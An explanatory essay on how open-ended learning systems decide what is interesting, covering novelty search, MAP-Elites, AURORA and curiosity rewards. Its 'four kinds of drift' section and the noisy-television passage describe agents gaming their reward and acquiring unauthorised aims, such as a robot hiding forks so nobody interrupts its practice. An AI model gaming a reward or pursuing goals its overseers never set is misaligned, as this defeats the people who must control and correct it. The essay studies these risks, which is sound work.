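# Who decides what counts as interesting in open-ended learning systems

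## What open-ended learning is and why it needs a criterion of interest

Open-ended learning is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to build systems that keep producing new behaviours, tasks or ideas, with no final goal. Most machine learning is closed-ended. The designers of a chess program or a spam filter, for example, fix what *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) calls the task, the vocabulary, the objective and the verifier (the test of success) before learning starts. An open-ended system has to find for itself what to work on next. The term comes from artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in software, where researchers wanted to reproduce the way biological evolution keeps producing new forms.

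An open-ended learner can find far more tasks than are worth learning. A household robot that practises while its owners are out could learn to set the table, but it could also learn to lay three forks in a row, then three forks with the middle one reversed, then the same pattern with a spoon at the end, and so on. Each arrangement is new and the robot can get better at making it, but nearly all of them are pointless. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same example, an agent bogged down in rearranging silverware, to argue that countless tasks not worth learning remain even after a filter has removed those the learner cannot yet learn. The robot therefore needs a criterion of interest, a rule or judge that decides which tasks it works on next and which results it keeps.

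In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error: it acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. The robot might get one point whenever the table ends up correctly laid. A curriculum is the sequence or mixture of tasks on which a learner trains. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), a research plan for agents that improve themselves, divides the curriculum into two decisions, which tasks the learner meets and when, and proposes to hand both to the agent in stages. An artefact is anything an open-ended system produces and may keep, whether a behaviour, a task, an image, a theorem or an idea. The archive is the store of kept artefacts, which the system compares with new ones. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad and mostly human-made data, such as the language model behind a chatbot.

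Robots that choose their own practice already exist. In *RoboACE* (2026), a robot-training system, an agent reads a profile of what the robot can do and where it still fails, then keeps, replaces or adds practice conditions. Investors are also funding work on open-ended algorithms. According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company expects the fastest route to superintelligence to be AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Jeff Clune, a Recursive founder who co-wrote *OMNI*, writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that open-ended algorithms carry risks of their own because they are creative.

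### A definition with an observer in it

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave the definition from which much recent work starts. An observer should call a system open-ended exactly when its stream of artefacts is, to that observer, both novel and learnable. To make this precise, let the system produce artefacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ in order. The observer has seen the first $t$ of them and has built a statistical model that predicts any later one. When artefact number $T$ arrives, the observer scores the prediction with a loss $\ell(t,T)$, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. Novelty is then the condition

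$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment $t$, pick any future artefact, and there is always a still later one that is harder to predict. (The $\mathbb{E}$ averages over whatever chance goes into making the artefacts.) Learnability holds the artefact fixed and varies the history instead:

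$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

An observer who has seen more of what came before predicts artefact $T$ better.

A television showing random static meets the learnability condition but not the novelty condition. The observer gradually learns that every pixel is equally likely to take any value, and after that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary kind of noise, each switch may surprise the observer, but having watched the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one, so the learnability condition fails.

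Hughes and colleagues give the example of a research student who reads another laboratory's papers. The student finds novelty in them if, for any paper, there is a later one that would have surprised the student more, given what the student knew at the start. Someone who knows Newtonian mechanics will find Maxwell's equations hard to foresee, quantum mechanics even more surprising, and present-day particle physics far out of reach. The student finds learnability if reading the earlier papers makes it easier to guess what is in the current one, which is part of what citations are for. But the student does not try to predict everything on the page, and may ignore the font but will pay close attention to a new method that beats the old ones.

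The formal conditions do not mention interestingness. Hughes and colleagues place it in the observer's choice of loss function, so the interesting parts of an artefact are those the observer has decided are useful to learn about. Suppose the robot builds ever more elaborate cutlery patterns out of its earlier ones. If an observer tries to predict the position of every fork, the patterns could pass both tests indefinitely. If a second observer watches the same robot and forks but tries to predict which household jobs the robot can now do, nothing on the table surprises her after the first week. The definition makes the question of what is interesting precise, but leaves the answer to whoever picks the loss function.

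*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that relying on an observer makes the definition subjective, but adopts it anyway. Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, people can test whether a system is open-ended, for instance by measuring how well humans predict it. That seems right. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might agree if their predictions approach Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of forecasting. This is less convincing, because two perfect forecasters can still score different features of the same table. The definition's only restriction on the loss is that the observer must fix it without knowledge of the system; otherwise an observer could throw the artefacts away and invent better ones.

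The observer's abilities matter as much as the observer's tastes. An oracle that already knew perfect play in Go would find nothing novel in successive versions of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, while an average human player would eventually be unable to learn from them. Hughes and colleagues hold that human observers should come first where safety is concerned. Within a working system, however, a component they call a proxy observer guides the search on the outside observer's behalf. For the robot, the owners are the outside observer, and the proxy is a few lines of software or a call to a language model.

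Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent gets any better at anything. Their alternative starts from reward. They ask how much information about the environment an agent needs, at minimum, to choose actions worth an average reward $\rho$, and call this amount the bit-equivalent of $\rho$:

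$$B_\rho = \inf_{A:\ \mathbb{E}[\bar r_\theta(A)]\ \ge\ \rho} I(\theta;A).$$

An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, keeps growing in proportion to time. The bit-equivalent of a reward is the least information about the environment that an agent's actions must carry to earn that reward on average. An environment where a robot chooses among a hundred cutlery arrangements is not open-ended, because identifying one arrangement takes at most $\log 100 \approx 4.6$ nats of information, however long the robot learns. Having infinitely many arrangements is not enough if each one's value is independent of the others', because the bit-equivalent then grows at most logarithmically. Zhu and Van Roy construct an environment that is open-ended. An action there is any finite selection from an endless list of components, of which only about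 one in six is worth including, so there is always another good component to find.

This solves the cutlery problem if someone has written a reward for useful housework, but for the household robot, that reward is what's in dispute. *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) instead defines interestingness relative to the agent. Something is interesting if it gives the agent new building blocks or new ways of combining them. A grip that also works on screwdrivers would qualify, but yet another fork pattern would not. Still, an agent can keep expanding its abilities forever in ways that no one in the house cares about.

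### Where somebody chooses

Under any definition, people make at least five choices before and during the search: which artefacts are possible, how to measure the differences between them, how to filter them for difficulty, who or what judges their worth, and which problems the system is meant to address.

The task space limits what a system can pursue before any criterion of interest is applied. If a robot's task language has words only for cutlery and tables, no criterion can lead it to do the laundry. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated 3D world. AdA draws on 25 billion task variants, but its novelty still starts to level off after about a month of training, partly because the task space is not rich enough. They also say that POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that cross them, will stop producing novelty once its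 agents can solve every terrain that its designers' parameters can describe. They add that people find AlphaGo's play novel and learnable largely because people invented Go, so the rules of the game had already determined much of what could be interesting. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), the difficulty is general, because most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to name the relevant entities and dimensions in advance, while novelty tends to appear along dimensions that nobody can fully anticipate.

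A measure of difference determines when the system treats two artefacts as the same. Usually a programmer picks a few numbers to summarise each artefact, called its behaviour descriptor, and novelty is the distance between those numbers and the ones already in the archive. Novelty search, for example, rewards only that distance. The robot has an endless supply of new things to do if its descriptor records fork positions in millimetres, but far fewer if it records which chores are finished. A cruder measure counts how rarely something has occurred, and *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) points out that the system then ends up visiting everything equally often and learning stagnates.

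A difficulty filter removes tasks that are too hard for the learner today and tasks from which it can learn nothing more. A common version tracks learning progress, the recent change in the learner's success or prediction error on a task. *RoboACE* uses a broader rule, in which the agent mixes new challenges with prerequisites and with familiar conditions that might reveal a lost skill. These filters prevent much wasted practice, but they don't exclude tasks that are learnable but uninteresting.

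The remaining consideration is worth, which can be judged by a person, a formula or a foundation model. According to *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026), exploring agents usually either define interestingness relative to themselves or take it from a foundation model, and nobody compares the result with what people actually select. It is even easier to overlook which problems the system is meant to serve. Hughes and colleagues want artefacts that are valuable to individual humans and to society, but a household with a newborn and a household with a wheelchair user would give the same robot different work, so a judge of worth needs to know which household the robot serves.

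### Goodhart's law

A criterion of interest is nearly always a stand-in for what a system's owners want. For example, they want a useful robot, but the software counts arrangements, tracks improvement or queries a language model. Goodhart's law describes how such stand-ins become unreliable under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through Keith Hoskin's rewording to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised the best-known version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

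*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the link between a goal and its proxy. The mildest, the regressional variant, requires only noise. If the measured score is $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $G$ is true worth, selecting for high $M$ also selects for high noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. If worth and noise both follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread, an artefact that scores 10 has an expected worth of 5, which is lower than its score but still higher than the expected worth of 2 for an artefact that scores 4. In the extremal variant, selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A robot that handles more objects per hour may be more useful, but only until it moves so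 fast that it starts breaking plates. The causal variant arises when an intervention in the system itself breaks the link, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering them. In the adversarial variant, a second agent with its own goals exploits the measure.

How bad this gets depends on the errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and discrepancy and finds only a very weak effect when the discrepancy follows a bell curve. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the effect is strong, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. Reasoning alone can't show which case applies to a given judge of interest. A language model might misjudge many tasks slightly, or judge nearly all of them well and a handful absurdly. An open-ended search would keep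 finding that handful, because it repeatedly generates many candidates, keeps the ones that score well and builds on them. Manheim and Garrabrant stress that these effects matter more the harder the proxy is optimised.

### Four kinds of drift

An open-ended system is supposed to change what it works on, so change alone doesn't indicate a problem. Drift occurs when what the system pursues moves away from what its designers wanted, and it takes four forms that need different remedies.

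Exploiting the criterion is a clear example of Goodhart's law. The robot nudges a fork by a millimetre, the software records a new arrangement, and the score rises although nothing else has improved. Zhang and colleagues describe the same failure for novelty measures in general, where an agent can generate many trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

A system that narrows may produce good artefacts but miss other kinds. The robot could learn to cook and to clean, but it stays at the table because it scores most reliably there. Zhang and colleagues warn that the way a programmer measures intrinsic motivation (reward that a learner generates for itself, for example from surprise) can bias the agent towards certain types of solution. Narrowing can occur even in a system that keeps producing real novelty. Hughes and colleagues concede that their two conditions do not guarantee coverage,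 and they cite a case in which researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and were simple enough for amateurs to learn.

A system loses relevance when its artefacts don't help with any problem people have, even if they are new, varied and difficult. For example, a kitchen robot might keep balancing spoons on forks in new structures instead of making dinner. Hughes and colleagues worry that a system exploring a domain as broad as all of mathematics or all proteins may "rabbit-hole" into obscure theorems or useless proteins, or that one working on a computer may keep to a few applications. The computer example is closer to narrowing. They present these failures as possibilities and cite no case of them happening.

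Acquiring new aims is the form that most worries safety researchers. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) says an agent has drifted when it shifts its governing objective without permission from an authenticated source. An agent that updates a related security library while fixing a login bug is still refining its task, but one that starts speeding up unrelated database queries has drifted. This can happen without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026) uses the term endogenous misalignment for cases in which an agent's own updates, made in response to realistic feedback and user pressure, lead it into unsafe behaviour. An example for the household robot would be hiding the forks so that nobody interrupts its practice. The authorisation test is harder to apply to the robot than to the login bug, because the owners never set a governing objective narrower than "find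 something worth learning", which would cover many surprising aims.

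## Novelty search and MAP-Elites, where the programmer defines difference

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, introduced novelty search and tried it on simulated robots in mazes. The programmer doesn't have to define what makes an artefact good, but does have to define what makes two artefacts different, and that definition determines much of what the search finds.

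### How novelty search scores an artefact

Novelty search runs on top of an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones by making slightly altered copies of those that score well. In the maze experiments, each candidate is a small neural network that steers a robot. The robot drives for a fixed time, and the program then reduces the whole drive to a behaviour descriptor. Here the descriptor is just two numbers, the coordinates of the place where the robot stopped. The program compares that place with the stopping places of the current population and of the robots in the archive. The novelty score is the mean distance to the $k$ nearest of them:

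$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x,\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_i$ is the $i$-th nearest neighbour of robot $x$. Robots with high scores get to breed, and any robot whose score exceeds a threshold also enters the archive. Without the archive, the population could wander from one region to another and back again, and collect a reward each time.

Lehman and Stanley set $k$ to 15, but this example uses three neighbours for simplicity. Suppose earlier robots stopped at (10, 11), (12, 10) and (10, 7). Robot A stops in the same corner, at (10, 10). Its distances to them are 1, 2 and 3, which average to a score of 2. Robot B stops on the far side of the maze, at (40, 50). Its distances are about 49, 49 and 52, so its score is about 50. If the archive threshold is 3, Lehman and Stanley's starting value, B enters and A almost certainly does not (every robot has a one in a thousand chance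 of entering whatever its score). As more robots stop near B, later robots that stop there will score lower too.

The programmer also chooses how to measure distance. Lehman and Stanley's longer paper, *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), squares the distances. In the example, squaring increases B's lead over A from 25-fold to about 540-fold but doesn't change the order.

### Why looking for the goal can fail

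Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with a conventional search for the maze's exit. Both methods used NEAT, an evolutionary method that starts with very small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, with the same settings. The robots had six sensors for walls and four that showed the direction of the goal. Only the reward differed. Goal search gave each robot 300 points minus its straight-line distance from the goal when time ran out. A third method assigned scores at random. Each method had 40 runs on each maze, with up to 250,000 robots per run.

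On the easier maze, novelty search and goal search both succeeded in every run, though goal search needed about three times as many robots on average (56,334 compared with 18,274). Random scoring succeeded in 21 runs. On the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of the 40 runs. Goal search succeeded in three (a later passage of the 2011 paper gives four) and random scoring in four.

The harder maze is deceptive, meaning that getting closer to the goal, as the score measures distance, leads away from any route that reaches it. Its dead ends run towards the goal and stop at a wall. Suppose one robot drives into a dead end and stops 30 units from the goal, scoring 270. Another takes a route that reaches the goal but first turns away from it, and runs out of time 80 units off, scoring 220. Goal search breeds from the first robot, whose descendants can do little but press against the wall,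 and loses the robots that had begun to find the way. Under novelty search, a dead end earns a high score only for the first few robots that stop in it. After that, a robot has to go somewhere else to score well.

Novelty search also worked on a harder problem, a simulated two-legged robot learning to walk. The descriptor recorded the robot's position once a second, while the conventional search rewarded distance travelled. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced walkers that covered 4.04 metres on average in 15 seconds, against 2.88 for the conventional search. Its best walker covered 13.7 metres, against 6.8. Once the search has found the different ways of falling over, a robot has to take a step to do anything new.

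Lehman and Stanley did not conclude that novelty search is better than searching for a goal. It has no tendency to refine a solution once it finds one, so they suggest using a conventional search to refine its best results. They also saw that the maze robots could keep producing novelty forever after reaching the exit, by stopping at slightly different points. Each new stopping point counts as a new ability, and the network behind it may be more complex than the last, but a person watching would just see a robot drive through a maze and stop. They concluded that "functional complexity alone is not interesting", which is also the problem with the household robot and its forks.

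### MAP-Elites keeps the best of each kind

Plain novelty search would keep a robot that walks badly in a new way and might lose one that walks well in a familiar way. Quality-diversity algorithms instead look for the best artefact of each of many kinds. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a particularly simple one, MAP-Elites. The user chooses a measure of quality and a few features of interest, then divides each feature into ranges to form a grid. The algorithm makes some random artefacts and puts each in the cell that matches its features. It then repeatedly picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of its artefact, and measures the copy's features and quality. The copy goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if the copy has higher quality than the artefact already there.

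Suppose an engineer is designing robot bodies, wants them fast, and cares about height and weight. Partway through the search, the grid holds these top speeds, in metres per minute:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 6 | empty |
| Tall | 7 | empty | 3 |

A new tall robot of medium weight moves at 2 metres per minute. It is the slowest robot so far, but it enters the grid because its cell is empty. A short robot of medium weight then moves at 5 metres per minute. It is faster than three of the robots now in the grid, but the algorithm discards it because the robot already in its cell moves at 6.

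Mouret and Clune score a search partly on coverage, the share of fillable cells that it has filled. If physics rules out a short and heavy robot, the slow newcomer raises coverage from four fifths to one. To measure quality, they divide each occupant's performance by the best that any run of any algorithm has reached in that cell. If those records are 5 and 6 for the short robots, and 10, 4 and 3 for the tall ones, the ratios are 0.8, 1, 0.7, 0.5 and 1. What they call global reliability is the average ratio across all fillable cells, with empty cells counted as zero, so the slow robot raises it from 0.7 to 0.8. Precision averages only the filled cells, so the same robot lowers it from 0.875 to 0.8. Reliability is the more useful measure for an owner who would rather have a poor robot of some kind than none.

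In one test, Mouret and Clune evolved neural networks to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites placed the networks on a grid of 512 by 512 cells according to two features, their connection cost and how far they divided into separate modules. Over 20 runs of each method, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm, a variant of novelty search and random sampling on coverage and on every measure of quality. Its best networks also outperformed those found by the conventional algorithm, which selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune called these data preliminary but offered a plausible explanation. When they traced the ancestry of some of the best networks, they found that the lines of descent passed through many distant regions of the grid, so a network that was mediocre in its own cell had often led to a good one elsewhere.

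Mouret and Clune's account of soft robots shows that the features come from what researchers want to see. In earlier work, Clune and colleagues had hoped to evolve bodies that used a stiff material resembling bone, but the evolved robots rarely used it, whatever settings the researchers tried. Rewarding bone might have produced robots with far too much of it. With MAP-Elites, researchers who want to see robots with bones can make the amount of bone one of the grid's features and see the best robot at each level.

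In 2025, Google DeepMind applied the idea to computer programs. In its AlphaEvolve system, language models rewrite programs and automatic tests score them. The system keeps selected programs in a store based partly on MAP-Elites. A person still has to write the scoring code.

### The same search under two descriptors

Grillotti and Cully (2022) point out in *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* that researchers have run MAP-Elites on the same six-legged robot with two different descriptors. One records the proportion of time that each leg touches the ground, with speed as the measure of quality. This produces a collection of different ways to walk fast, which is useful if a leg breaks. The other records where the robot is after three seconds of walking, which produces a collection of ways to get to different places, useful for finding a way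 around a building. Two gaits that lead to the same spot can count as different under the first descriptor, but under the second they compete for one place in the collection. Neither descriptor is wrong, but a programmer who chooses the first has decided that coping with damage matters more than reaching different places.

A badly chosen descriptor can be worse than none. *Quality Diversity* (2016) compared 15 kinds of search in three mazes, running each kind 20 times per maze. Some searches used the robot's stopping place as the descriptor. Others used the compass direction it mostly faced in each fifth of its drive, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ kinds of behaviour. On the two harder mazes, every search that used direction alone made less progress than a plain search for the goal, and every search that included the stopping place made more. On the hardest maze, only one of the direction-only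 methods found any solutions, and it found two in 20 runs. Direction alone worked poorly because a robot can face north, east, south and west in every possible order without leaving the first dead end. Even on the easiest maze, where three MAP-Elites runs with direction as the descriptor filled all 1,024 cells, many of those cells held robots that only drove around inside the trap.

In *Quality Diversity*, a descriptor is aligned with quality if finding new behaviour tends also to find better behaviour. An earlier study, *Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (2015), had shown that alignment affects how well these algorithms perform. But the differences people want to see are usually not aligned with quality. A designer may want walking creatures with two, four and six legs, but changing the number of legs doesn't alone make a creature walk better. In the 2016 experiments, driving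 the search with an aligned descriptor and an unaligned one at the same time partly solved this problem. A combination that rewarded both new stopping places and new patterns of direction, and kept the better of similar robots, was among the best methods in all three mazes at finding good robots of every directional kind.

In the original maze experiment, novelty search did not use the location of the exit, but its programmers knew that the task was to reach a place, and they chose a descriptor that recorded places. If they had recorded directions instead, *Abandoning Objectives* might have reported a failure.

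### When there is too much to explore

Lehman and Stanley varied the descriptor to see when novelty search would stop solving the hard maze. In one variation they recorded the robot's position 200 times during the drive, which makes a descriptor of 400 numbers. Two robots that stop in the same corner then count as different if they took different routes. The search still solved the maze about as quickly as before, even though endless detours could now count as novel. Their explanation is that NEAT begins with simple networks, which can produce only simple routes, so the search finds sensible ways of driving before erratic ones.

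Discarding information also did little harm, provided that distant places stayed distinct. In one test, a grid was laid over the maze and all robots that stopped in the same square counted as identical. Performance held up on all but the two coarsest grids, and even with a grid of 16 squares the search took only about three times as long as the original. Performance did suffer when the descriptor was the robot's distance from the goal. All stopping places on a circle around the goal then count as the same, including a dead end on one side and a promising corridor on the other. With this descriptor, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs.

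Novelty search did worst when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, so that robots could drive off into empty space. It then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and goal search solved it in 2. The descriptor was the same two numbers that had worked in 39 of 40 runs. So the descriptor's length matters less than what a robot must do to count as novel. Inside the walls, a robot has to learn to steer to reach a new place, while outside it only has to set off at a slightly different angle.

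Long descriptors are a problem for grids because every added feature multiplies the number of cells, and most of the combinations may be physically impossible. *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors* (Cully, 2019) cites a maze test with 20 features in which ordinary MAP-Elites filled 0.5% of its cells, while a variant that placed its cells only where real behaviour could fall filled 40%. But that variant needs examples of realistic behaviour in advance, and if all the examples show a robot moving forwards, the search will never find reverse movement.

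### Minimal criteria

One way to deal with worthless novelty is to set a minimum standard. Lehman and Stanley take the idea from nature, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to reproduce. A search could likewise reward novelty only among artefacts that pass some basic test. In the open maze, for example, the test might be that the robot stops inside the outer boundary. In experiments in two mazes, novelty search with such a minimal criterion found solutions more consistently than either plain novelty search or search for the goal.

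*Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) dropped both the descriptor and the novelty archive, so no programmer had to define how one maze differs from another. Mazes and the robots that drive through them evolve together. A robot may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze if at least one robot solves it. A single run produced a wide range of increasingly complex mazes, along with robots that could solve them.

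Someone still has to write the test, and it's hard to know how strict to make it. If the household robot may keep only arrangements at which a person could eat dinner, most of the fork patterns disappear, but forty ways of folding the napkins remain. A stricter test could remove those too, but it might also remove the clumsy first attempts from which useful skills develop. The search would then have the same weakness as the goal search that bred only from robots in the dead end. A minimal criterion works best when people can say what is worthless more easily than what is interesting, which is often true of mazes but less often of housework.

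### AURORA learns the descriptor from data

Cully's algorithm, AURORA, learns the behaviour descriptor from the robot's own sensor data instead of having the programmer choose it. It starts by running random controllers and recording sensor data from each one. It then trains a compression method on the recordings, such as an autoencoder, a neural network that reduces each recording to a few numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Those numbers (two, in Cully's experiments) become the descriptor, which an ordinary quality-diversity search uses to decide what is new. After a while, AURORA retrains the autoencoder on everything in the archive and recalculates all the descriptors. If two controllers that used to look different now have nearly the same descriptor, they compete for one place, so the archive often shrinks before it grows again.

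Nobody labels any behaviour as interesting, or even as different. The standard of difference also changed during the search, because Cully retrained the autoencoder six times in 5,000 rounds, at growing intervals. Early on, most new behaviours produce unfamiliar sensor data, as *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) notes, so an encoder trained only on the first random attempts would soon be out of date.

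AURORA treats two behaviours as different when the encoder compresses their recordings into different numbers. In Cully's first test, a machine threw a projectile and AURORA received the projectile's position at 50 moments. A person who knows some physics can describe a throw by the height and distance of its highest point. AURORA's collection was spread over the possible throws in nearly the same way as one built with that expert descriptor. On a measure of mismatch where zero is a perfect match, AURORA scored about 0.05 with simple linear compression and 0.10 with an autoencoder. A search that used the machine's force and angle settings as the descriptor scored 0.69, because large ranges of settings produce almost identical throws.

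In the second test, a robot arm pushed a puck around a table with four walls. AURORA with an autoencoder found about as varied a set of trajectories as a search that used the puck's final position. Its collection was less even, though, and more of its pucks came to rest near the walls, although nobody had specified a preference for the edges. Cully suggests that the puck loses energy when it bounces, which makes it easier to stop near a wall in many different ways.

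People still choose what AURORA records. Cully gave it only the puck's path, so two different arm swings counted as the same behaviour if the puck moved the same way. *Discovering Unsupervised Behaviours from Full-State Trajectories* (2022) used recordings of the robot's full state instead, which include much more information but don't separate what matters from what doesn't. If the household robot's recording included the brightness of the room, laying the table at noon and laying it at dusk could count as different skills.

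Even so, *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery* (2022) found that AURORA lost very little performance compared with MAP-Elites using a predefined descriptor. Grillotti and Cully make the more serious criticism that AURORA tries to cover everything a robot can do, relevant or not. An archive has limited room, so each useless behaviour may take the place of a useful one.

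Grillotti and Cully's remedy is to let a task change how distance is measured. From time to time, a program tries to carry out the task with the behaviours in the archive, and stores the ones it used in a separate list. A new behaviour's relevance is one divided by its average distance to the nearest behaviours on that list, and the algorithm multiplies its distances to the rest of the archive by this number. Suppose a behaviour must be at least 0.5 away from everything in the archive to enter, and two newcomers are each 0.3 away from their closest neighbour. One is an average of 0.5 from the nearest useful behaviours, so its relevance is 2, its distance counts as 0.6, and it gets in. The other is an average of 4 away, so its distance counts as only 0.075 and it stays out unless it can beat the neighbour it resembles. With a simulated six-legged robot, this method produced collections suited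 to navigating, moving forward at speed or doing half-rolls, depending on which of the three was set as the task.

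## Learning progress, where the learner's own improvement decides

Novelty search and its relatives compare artefacts with one another, so somebody has to choose what the comparison measures. Other criteria depend only on the learner, and reward it for things like being surprised or getting better at something. Such rewards are a form of intrinsic motivation, a term from psychology. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, observe that infants often ignore the toys adults pick for them and play with keys or magazines instead. They also cite psychologists who held that exploration is most rewarding at an intermediate level of novelty. A robot needs a formula for that level, and researchers have proposed several, most of them to fix problems with an earlier one.

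### Rarity and surprise

The simplest formula rewards the learner for situations it has rarely encountered. But a household robot's camera almost never records exactly the same image twice, so a programmer again has to choose a descriptor that determines which images count as the same.

Rewarding an agent for prediction error removes the need to count. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, traces the idea to his 1990 work, in which a neural network predicted what an agent would sense next and the agent received a reward proportional to the network's error. Suppose a robot pushes a cup, and the network predicts that the cup will slide. If the cup tips over instead, the reward is large. After enough pushes, the network predicts the tipping, the reward shrinks, and the robot moves on to something else.

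Rewarding agents for prediction error works surprisingly well in games. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents on prediction error alone in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, without showing them the score. One version still collected more points than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually grew so long that they broke the game emulator.

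### The noisy-television problem

Prediction error fails when something stays unpredictable however long the learner watches. Burda and colleagues tested this by running what had been a thought experiment. They built a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, while agents that also earned a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that let agents change the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training.

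Suppose the agent's error in an unexplored corridor starts at 8 and falls to 1 as it learns the layout, while its error on the next television picture starts at 8 and stays there. After a few visits, the higher error at the television gives the agent more reward than any corridor does. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking, because the agent gets the most reward by doing something that teaches it nothing.

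A robot can fall into the same trap without a television. Oudeyer and colleagues imagine one that keeps running into a wall at full speed. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall, so each collision surprises the robot. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) tried to avoid such traps by predicting only the features of a scene that the agent's actions can influence, so that leaves moving in the wind would earn no reward. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that this fails when the agent holds the television's remote control, because its own actions then cause the noise.

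### Paying for improvement

The remedy is to reward change in the learner. Information gain, which Schmidhuber and colleagues used in 1995, measures how far an observation shifts the learner's beliefs. Suppose the robot thinks a closed drawer is equally likely to hold forks or spoons. If the robot opens the drawer and finds forks, its probability for forks rises from 1/2 to 1, a gain of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Opening the drawer again yields no gain, and neither does seeing another frame of static once the robot has learned that static is random.

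Learning progress instead measures how much the learner's error falls, an idea Schmidhuber published in 1991. The agent receives a reward of 3 if its error in the corridor drops from 8 to 5, and no reward if its error on the television stays at 8.

Learning progress has to be measured by comparing errors on similar activities. Suppose a robot's prediction error is 9 while it practises gripping and 2 while it follows a light with its camera. If the program compares only the latest error with the one before, switching from gripping to the light looks like an improvement of 7, and the robot can collect rewards by switching back and forth. Oudeyer and colleagues' system avoids this by dividing the robot's experience into regions, each with its own predictor and record of errors. When a region holds too many examples, the program splits it in two so that actions in each half have similar consequences.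 The robot usually chooses an action from the region where error has recently fallen fastest, and occasionally acts at random.

They tested it on a simulated robot with two wheels, a variable sound and a toy. Sounds in one frequency range made the toy move at random, sounds in a second made it jump to the robot, and sounds in a third made it stop, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The robot had to predict that distance. After about 250 random steps, it concentrated on the sounds that made the toy jump to it, which was the easiest case. Once it predicted these well, it moved on to the sounds that stopped the toy. It largely avoided the random range throughout. Over 100 repetitions, it learned to predict the stopped toy's distance about 2.6 times faster than a robot that acted at random.

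Schmidhuber's later version, compression progress, treats learning as finding shorter descriptions. The learner stores everything it has sensed, and when it finds a pattern, its reward is the number of bits the pattern saves. A full account also subtracts the bits needed to state the pattern. Suppose a week of the household robot's records takes 10,000 bits. The robot discovers that breakfast dishes appear at eight every morning. Stating this rule takes 200 bits, and the rest of the record shrinks to 7,000. The reward is 2,800 bits, and finding the same rule again earns nothing. A dark room and a screen of white noise are equally boring on this measure because neither offers any further compression. Schmidhuber extends the idea to music, where a listener should next choose a song that they haven't just heard ten times and that isn't too strange to follow.

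### How well progress works as a reward

A learner rewarded for progress avoids noise much better than one rewarded for surprise, but it doesn't always do better than one that chooses evenly. In *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, Mittal and Gupta (2026) trained a model on 24 families of learnable grid puzzles and 8 families of pure noise. With a reward for prediction error, the model spent half of its training on noise. With a reward for progress it spent 22%, slightly less than the 25% that comes from choosing evenly. Final accuracy was 33.8% for prediction error, 38.7% for progress and 37.6% for choosing evenly.

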